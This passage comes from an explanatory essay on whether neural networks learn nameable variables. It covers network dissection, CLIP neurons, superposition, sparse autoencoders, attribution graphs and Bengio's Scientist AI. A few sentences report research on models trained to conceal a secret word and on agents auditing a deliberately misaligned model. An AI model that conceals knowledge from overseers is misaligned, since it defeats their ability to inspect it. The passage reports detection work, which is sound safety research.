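| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered the original accuracy by 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy, regardless of whether they matched words, but units that were important for many scenes also tended to match words better.

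Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had come to a more sceptical conclusion. They measured how selective a unit is for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the harm caused by removing it. In networks for photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

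The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Morcos and colleagues measured the effect on all classes together, and a network with 365 classes could fail completely on ski resorts while losing less than 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a selective unit made the network worse at specific classes, but improvements in other classes often hid the loss. Several units may also represent the same concept, so removing one has little effect.

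Removing units from a finished network can't show whether it needed to form them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added average selectivity to the quantity that training minimises, so that networks learned to avoid selective units. On small photographs in ten classes, they reduced selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level, and accuracy fell by only about 2%. On a harder set of images, a milder penalty improved accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity instead made networks significantly worse.

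Leavitt and Morcos also searched for selective mixtures of units and found that selectivity had fallen there too, which suggests that the penalty had not simply moved the selective variables from single units to mixtures.

A unit can match a word without being selective for a single class. A fur unit that responds equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses, four of ten classes, scores only 0.5 for class selectivity. But such a unit can't exist when selectivity is close to zero, because its average activity differs between classes. A network therefore seems able to sort pictures into ten classes nearly as well without most of its nameable units. This is a problem for the view that networks must use such units to recognise things. It is less of a problem for Bengio, because he expected nameable variables to help mainly with reasoning and unfamiliar situations, and Leavitt and Morcos tested their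 networks on the same kind of pictures they had trained them on.

### Trees and doors in image generators

Generative adversarial networks allow a more direct test of what a unit does, because the unit's effect is visible in the generated picture. They also learn without labels. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that generate pictures of rooms and churches. It used a separate network to label the objects in these pictures, then matched units with words as before.

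In a network trained on images of living rooms, almost no units in the first layer matched objects, though two tended to match ceilings. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects or their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

Goyal and Bengio cite this result against independent variables, and the pattern partly supports them. Object units become rarer again in the last layers, so being closer to the finished picture can't be the only thing that makes a unit match an object. However, the first layer of such a network divides the picture into just 4 × 4 squares, so its units could hardly trace the outline of a sofa whatever they represented. The coarse grid can't be the whole explanation either, because layer 4 has only 8 × 8 squares and 65 of its 512 units matched sofas. Also, the generator starts from independent random numbers, and Bau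 and colleagues did not match those numbers with words, only the outputs of later steps, beginning with the first layer.

With 65 units for sofas, the code is local in a loose sense. Each unit stands for one kind of thing, but other units stand for the same kind. In the later study, a unit for windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network often drew windows without activating that unit.

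A unit's name also depends on whether people or an automatic method assigns it. For a living-room network, people consistently agreed on a word for each of 201 of the 512 units in layer 4. They called one unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 pictures that activated it most, but the automatic method called it "ceiling" because the unit often marked ceilings in a larger sample. Another unit reliably marked the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. People could easily describe these bars, but the automatic method had no word for them.

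Bau and colleagues then switched groups of units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to a high value. They measured the causal effect as the difference in how much of the object appeared. Switching off 20 tree units in a church network removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. Switching units this way is close to an intervention in Bengio's sense.

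In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units could erase most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or less dense. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network treats chairs as a necessary part of a conference room. Alternatively, more than 20 units may contribute to them.

Switching on 20 door units at a spot on a building added a door whose size and style suited the building. Switching them on in the sky or on a tree produced no door. The network has evidently learned something about where doors belong, which is the kind of relation between high-level variables that Bengio hoped for. The experiment doesn't show whether that relation involves only a few variables, and Bau and colleagues could not explain how later layers suppress a door in the sky.

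### A Spider-Man unit in CLIP

The units described so far respond to things that look alike. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports more abstract units in the image half of CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, pictures of spiders and images of the word "spider". Others respond to emotions, holidays, art styles or parts of the world. By contrast, a unit for people in an older image network responded to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings or text.

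Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that people could name, such as one unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

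Goh and colleagues used CLIP's units to build a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with an average of only three units per class. Its top five guesses included the right class 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few units. The units' abstraction can also cause errors. OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, describes how dollar signs added to a picture of a dog could activate a unit for finance and lead CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank.

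CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it recognises and represents each of them with several units together. A unit for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to Mike Pence. CLIP often recognises San Francisco in photographs, but OpenAI found no unit for the city and no simple combination of units such as "California" and "city". OpenAI suspects that CLIP represents San Francisco as a direction or as something more complicated.

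The closest parallel in biology is the concept cell. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded brain cells in eight people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Of 993 signals, each from a single cell or a small group, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. Only 8 of the 132 responded to both a person or thing and its written name. A stricter study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found that 86 of 314 cells that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the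 brain has one cell per concept, because they showed each patient only about 90 pictures in a session, and finding one that activated a cell among so few suggests that the cell would also respond to other things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the best-known cell, which responded to Jennifer Aniston, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. CLIP's units also respond to loosely associated things.

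CLIP's training on captions probably explains much of its abstraction. Photographs and drawings of Spider-Man share few pixels, but people describe both with the same word. This fits Bengio's view that language helps a learner find good abstractions. However, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes similar units in a transformer that had learned from text alone and later received images as input. Changing these units could remove concepts from the captions it wrote.

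### Larger networks, and more concepts than units

Larger networks have not made the typical unit easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which people tried to interpret nine vision networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made this easier, and the newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones. Bau and colleagues had found in 2017 that deeper networks matched more distinct concepts, but those networks often had more units too. Relative to its number of units, VGG matched more concepts than the deeper networks did. A larger network can contain more nameable units even if its average unit is no clearer.

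Some units may be unclear because the network has too few of them. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that if a network has more independent concepts than units, it can't give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Some units then have to represent several concepts, which researchers call superposition. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, too few to have one for each of Broden's 1,197 words.

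But a shortage of units may not be the only limit on the number of concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues increased that layer to 768 units and found more distinct concepts, but 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant further increase. They suggest that the network may have been unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, which looks for such units in networks that process tables of data, still calls it a fundamental question whether single units correspond to single concepts. But much of the field no longer treats single units as special. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" broadly enough to include directions and the features of sparse autoencoders, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "neuron" the same way. *ConceptTracer*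 (2026), a tool for matching individual units with known concepts, is an exception, and the paper calls this kind of analysis underexplored.

All these methods favour concepts that people already have words for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers have paid little attention to concepts that matter to a network but don't fit human categories. A unit without a name may therefore represent a mixture of several nameable concepts or a single concept that nobody has named, and a low overlap score doesn't show which.

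## Features found inside language models

Units that match a single word seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One of the researchers rated a mixed sample of units and directions without knowing which was which. The median unit scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any idea of what it represented.

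The Anthropic researchers suspected that the model had nameable variables, but along directions that didn't line up with its units. Bengio's proposal allows for this, but someone still has to find those directions.

### Three features in two units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units. Suppose a network has to record whether a passage contains Korean text, a web request or a citation, but has only two units. It can represent the three features as directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Korean, (−0.5, 0.87) for a web request and (−0.5, −0.87) for a citation. The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replaces a negative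 result with zero.

| Features present | The two units | Dot products (Korean, request, citation) | Final readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Web request | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Citation | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Korean and web request | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readout is perfect, although neither unit can be named after a single feature. The first unit, for example, is positive for Korean and negative for the other two. When two features are present, they interfere, and each comes out at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the readout is zero.

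Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. The alternative is to give two features a unit each and always guess the same value for the third. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared errors are

sharing the units: 1.5p²(1 + p)

leaving one feature out: p(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.00015, and leaving one feature out gives 0.0099, about 65 times as much. With p = 0.5, sharing gives the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. If no passage ever contained two of the features, sharing would cause no error.

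Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with two units on five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Most topics are absent from most passages, so superposition should be useful in a language model.

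Mixed units have causes other than a shortage of units. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one unit could be active at a time, and individual units still responded to several things. They explain this with an example of a single on-off unit and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the unit detects one situation, the model can give the correct word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit detects either of two situations, the model always splits its probability between two words. The loss is then ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours this unit even though it is harder to name.

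### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers train it on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder has one unit for each feature in a dictionary, which is usually much larger than the layer it describes. For activations x, feature i has the value

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ:

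x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalises feature activity, so the encoder learns to represent each x with few features. In the example above, a dictionary with three entries could learn the three directions. It would then represent the uninformative pair (−0.5, −0.87) as one active feature for citations.

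The features come without names. A person can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, but large dictionaries have millions of features, so researchers usually use a language model instead. The model reads some passages along with the feature's activations and writes an explanation. It then predicts the activations on new passages from the explanation alone. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

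Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 units. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. In the blind rating, where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, the median score for features was 12. Given a feature's explanation, a language model could also tell with 74% accuracy which words the feature made more likely. Accuracy was 58% for units, and guessing gives 50%. One feature responded to Hebrew text, and its correlation with the closest unit was only 0.1. A dictionary for a second, separately trained model had a feature whose correlation with the Hebrew one was 0.92, so the Hebrew feature probably wasn't an accident of one training run.

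In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

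The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, Japanese text and photographs, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This was an intervention on a named variable, but it pushed the variable far outside its normal range, so it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

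### When a feature misses what its name covers

A feature that represents one of Bengio's variables should be active whenever its name applies. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that sparse autoencoders often learn features that stay inactive in some cases where their names apply, and that the sparsity penalty causes these gaps.

Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short". An ideal dictionary would have a feature for each, and both would be active on "short", giving a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. But the "short" feature can also absorb part of the "starts with S" feature by using the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, while the "starts with S" feature is switched off for this one word. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to about 1.41.

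Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, the autoencoder's detector for the second stayed inactive whenever the first was present. They then looked at Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One feature detected words that start with S fairly well but was inactive on "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S". The "short" feature was about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing this component eliminated the "short" feature's effect on how the model spelled the word.

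The same problem appeared in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was worse in larger and sparser ones. None of the released dictionaries detected first letters as well as an ordinary linear readout did. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known, but the mechanism should affect any general concept with specific cases. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of "pig" and "mammal", and adds a measure for cases where a general feature is only partly absorbed.

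The sparsity Bengio proposed limits how many links each variable has, whereas the autoencoder's penalty limits how many features are active at once. The penalty favours merging "pig" and "mammal" because the link between them is very strong.

### Dictionaries that disagree

The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features they found three, and with 16,384 many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. Templeton and colleagues found that rare concepts need large dictionaries. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens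 would need a dictionary with roughly a billion active features to get its own feature.

Splitting isn't necessarily a problem, since people also have both general and specific words. A more worrying problem is that two dictionaries of the same size can disagree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random starting points. The dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

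Features can also get good label scores in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the features got label scores close to those from the trained model. In a control that gave each token a different random input every time it appeared, scores were near chance. Random networks apparently preserve enough of the structure of the text for an autoencoder to find features that a label can describe.

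The random models preserved mostly simple features, which tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had found much the same in their own random model, where they could interpret the features for single tokens but few of the others. The result shows that an average label score measures whether names fit, and a name like "the token *file*" is easy to fit. It doesn't show that a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge is an illusion.

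### Simple baselines, and the case for dictionaries

In 2025, several groups tested whether features were useful for practical tasks, with disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a linear readout of all the activations detected harmful requests nearly perfectly, even unfamiliar kinds, while readouts restricted to a few features generalised worse. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for features, even with few examples or wrong labels, where they had expected features to help. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that the difference between the average activations with and without a concept was a better detector of that concept than a dictionary feature. Asking the model to write about the concept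 in the prompt also worked better than using the feature.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied that these tasks all start from a concept somebody has already chosen, and that dictionaries are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This seems right, and it is relevant because Bengio also asks whether the variables appear without someone specifying them. But researchers still need a way to check what a dictionary discovers. On steering, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been picking the wrong features. A feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce it, and steering improved two- to threefold when they kept only features with a suitable effect on the output.

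Others changed the autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced one version of the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian dolls, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The smallest dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations by itself, so more specific features in the larger dictionaries can't cover the cases its general features miss. This reduces absorption. It should also give a dictionary some of the structure of ordinary vocabulary, in which "bird" covers "chicken" and "chicken" covers "rooster".

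### Do features form a hierarchy?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of autoencoder on images, where it's easy to see what a feature responds to. The activations came from CLIP, DINOv2 (an image network trained without captions) and Gemma 4 E2B (a language model that also accepts images). Each autoencoder had about 6,144 features, and the researchers counted at most 64 as active at a time.

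Most autoencoders don't label which features are general and which are specific, so the researchers inferred this from which features were active together. For example, "tennis" becomes a parent of "tennis racket" if the tennis feature is active in at least 90% of the cases where the tennis racket feature is active, with the strongest cases given more weight. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to evaluate them. They removed very small groups and features with implausibly many children. The table shows the results for CLIP.

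| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Features on the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits on active features | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Separate penalties for groups of features | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Hierarchy built in | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| Features chosen one after another | 0 | 0 | 0 |

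The last method reconstructed the activations most accurately, so a dictionary can describe them well without forming any hierarchy. The method picks each feature to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, which probably makes related features less likely to be active together.

Counting the links does little to show whether they make sense, so Grandien and colleagues used seven measures that cover three kinds of question. Two of these are whether each feature responds to similar images and whether the hierarchy fits the features' meanings. In a hierarchy that fits, a parent responds to more varied images than its children do, and the children of one parent resemble each other. They checked the variety test on ImageNet's human-made categories, and about 94% of the parent-child pairs passed.

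The remaining measures concern activity on individual images. "Tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is, though the 90% rule largely guarantees this. "Tennis" should usually be at least as active as "tennis racket", and the two should become more active together. When "tennis" is active, one of its children should usually be active too.

In the standard autoencoder, parents were more general in meaning than their children, and siblings were similar, but the activation strengths of parents and children were poorly matched. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. The general feature may weaken as the specific one gets stronger, but it doesn't switch off the way "starts with S" did on "short". Soft absorption appeared in all the methods that produced a hierarchy, including both Matryoshka versions, although those did reduce the original kind of absorption. Grandien and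 colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activity might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

Building in the hierarchy made parent and child features activate together but didn't make the links between them meaningful. Parents were typically more specific than their children, and many children had no clear meaning. In one case, a parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no obvious connection to either.

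The version with nested limits was the most successful. It placed roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and chickens under birds. It also placed angels under birds, presumably because of their wings. But around 1,700 of its features on CLIP, about half of those in its hierarchy, overlapped by more than half with their closest sibling, measured by the images that activated them. The overlap was mostly at lower levels, so some of the hierarchy's depth may come from near-duplicates.

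Captions also affected the hierarchy. In CLIP, one feature covered swimming pools and billiards tables, which look different but share the word "pool". DINOv2 was trained without captions, and the same method still found a hierarchy of 1,976 features in it. This is mildly encouraging for Bengio's hope that a learner could form people's concepts without language. However, the study used the networks' own representations, not people's judgements, to measure similarity, and it didn't test text. At least one automatic label was also a poor fit, since the feature labelled "asheville" mostly responded to birds against the sky.

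### How features lead to an answer

A link from "bird" to "chicken" describes how the categories overlap, not whether one causes the other. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs, which show the causal links between features during a single computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

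The method first replaces a part of each layer with a dictionary trained to predict that part's output from its input, rather than to reconstruct existing activations. For a given prompt, it also holds the model's attention pattern fixed. Each feature's input, before its threshold, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3, and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the input of a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The link between them in the resulting graph has a weight of 1.2. The method calculates these weights for all active features, adds nodes for whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce, and removes the weakest links.

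For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Together, these activate the features that promote "Austin". A weaker link runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly uses a shortcut. To test the route through Texas, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

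The "Texas" variable is much closer to what Bengio wanted than a list of features. It appears in neither the question nor the answer, it has an ordinary name, and changing it changes what depends on it in the right way. The variable is a group of directions that the researchers assembled and named by hand.

The researchers got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the graphs for those prompts omit much of the mechanism, including why the model attends to particular tokens. In a smaller, 18-layer model, a version that used the dictionaries throughout chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

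The arrows also describe causes inside the model, which can differ from causes in the world. An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" doesn't mean that Dallas causes Texas. If a prompt gives a village's temperature and asks for its altitude, a model may well estimate the altitude from the temperature. A correct graph would then have an arrow from temperature to altitude, even though physically altitude affects temperature. Testing whether a model represents the physical direction would require comparing prompts in which somebody observes the temperature with prompts in which somebody sets it with heaters. A model that represents this difference should revise its altitude estimate only when the temperature is observed.

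### Models with very few connections

All these methods search for variables after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models in a way meant to make their units easier to understand. They forced almost all the connection weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each unit could interact with only a few others.

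In one task, the model has to close a quoted string in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Each variable is represented by a single unit, and the links between them are few enough to draw by hand.

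The parts of the model needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally accurately. But zeroing more of the weights made the models less capable, and training and running them took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, though the researchers hadn't managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

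This is arguably better evidence for Bengio's assumption than the dictionaries are. Limiting how many other units each unit depends on, which is more like a sparse factor graph, produced clean units at least on small tasks, whereas Bricken and colleagues had failed to get them by limiting how many units could be active at once. But the nameable variables were very simple, and nobody has shown that the same approach would produce a unit for something like "the pile will fall".

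### Translating activations into sentences

A dictionary gives a feature a direction first and a name afterwards. Newer methods go straight from activations to text. An activation oracle, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines it, is a modified copy of a model that receives another copy's activations in its prompt and answers questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short English explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to recover h. Training them together reduces the average of

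1 − cos(reconstruction from z, h)

which is 0 when the reconstruction points in exactly the right direction. English thus takes the place of the learned dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. The two copies don't invent their use of English from nothing, because they first train on summaries of the preceding text that Claude wrote.

A high cosine between a reconstruction and the original activation can be misleading if all of a model's activations point in similar directions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations, then rescaling. If the cosine is 0.9 with the right activation and averages 0.6 with wrong ones, the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

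A perfect score wouldn't prove that an explanation is true. The reconstructor could learn to extract information from the choice of words, just as a concept bottleneck's score for "has wings" can also encode a bird's species. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour as training went on, but also contained more details that the context didn't support. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser on the full range of activations that fit an explanation, instead of a single best guess. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

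Better checks test whether an explanation reveals facts that the researchers already know. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained to conceal a secret word. Putting the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's into words revealed the secret word in most cases. One test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. Across the study's tests of hidden knowledge, and for almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents using other methods.

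These results show that the explanations contain information about the activations, but not that the model uses it, because a verbaliser could report something the model never acts on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* distinguishes how much a reconstruction changes when someone reverses a claim from how sensitive the model is to the same reversal, and argues that the two differ in practice. The verbaliser may also describe the same activation in different sentences each time, so the explanations don't yet provide a fixed list of variables to connect in a graph.

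## Sentences as variables in the Scientist AI design

Bengio's recent work starts with sentences, whereas a verbaliser produces them from a network's activations. In the Scientist AI, a design from his Montreal nonprofit LawZero, each basic variable is a sentence that is either true or false, and a network estimates the probability that it is true. Nobody has to search for these variables or name them afterwards, so the design sets aside Bengio's 2017 question of whether a learner without language would arrive at people's concepts. But it raises the question of whether a variable that starts with a name will keep that name's meaning during training.

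### Reasoning text as a hidden variable

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out some reasoning. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treated this text as a latent variable, meaning one that helps to explain the data but that nobody observes. Bengio was a co-author. If X is the question, Y the answer and Z the reasoning between them, then

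p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z)

where the sum covers every possible text Z.

One task Hu and colleagues used was classifying a line about a film as subjective or objective. Suppose the line is "A deeply moving storyline" and the model can give only two reasons. It writes "This review expresses personal feelings" with probability 0.2, and then answers "subjective" 90% of the time. It writes "This review describes the plot" with probability 0.8, and then answers "subjective" 10% of the time. The overall probability of "subjective" is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. Given that "subjective" is the right answer, the probability of the first reason rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%. Hu and colleagues wanted a model that writes each reason with its updated probability, which statisticians call the posterior.

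Nobody can compute the sum for real text, because even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ texts. A language model can easily score a finished text, but to choose even the first token of Z correctly, it would have to consider every way the text might continue.

Hu and colleagues got around this by training the model as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Bengio and others had developed the method to find varied candidates in scientific discovery, such as biological sequences. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to a reward. Here the reward R is the probability that the original language model gives to the question, the reasoning and the answer together. For any text and a longer text that begins with it, training reduces

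(log [q(longer) · R(shorter) / (q(shorter) · R(longer))])²

where q is the probability that the network writes exactly that text and then stops. If the longer text has half the reward, the network should write it half as often. Only ratios of rewards matter, so the enormous sum cancels out.

In the film example, reinforcement learning that only maximises reward would end up writing only the first reason. Hu and colleagues showed the difference by asking a model for random whole numbers up to 100. Its choices were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed.

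On the film task, the trained model wrote ten reasons for each new line, answered after each one and took a majority vote. With 10 labelled examples it was right 71.4% of the time, against 64.3% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With 20 examples the figures were 81.1% and 69.1%, but with 50 the advantage disappeared (87.7% and 89.7%).

The arithmetic results were more striking. The model had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that accepted only two at a time, which required planning the steps. It trained on problems with three or four numbers.

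| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The GFlowNet's lead over supervised fine-tuning probably comes partly from extra data. It had 50 problems with worked steps and another 1,000 with only the answers, which fine-tuning on worked steps can't use. Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's failure partly to the reward, because the 6-billion-parameter model that supplied it couldn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. That failure is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, which has since become a standard way to train reasoning models. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) cites later studies that applied GFlowNets to mathematics and to models that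 accept images.

For Bengio's programme, the main limitation is that each text is a value of one variable, Z. "This review expresses personal feelings" and "The reviewer describes an emotion" must share probability, although both can be true. A low probability may only mean that the model would have worded the thought differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out an earlier version of the Scientist AI, therefore separates the probability of an event from the probability of the words that describe it. If each sentence is its own variable, both sentences about the review can have a probability of 0.9. One can also multiply probabilities along an argument. If "the bridge is closed" has a probability of 0.8, and "the bus is late" has a probability of 0.9 given that the bridge is closed, the probability that both are true is 0.72.

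### A variable for every statement

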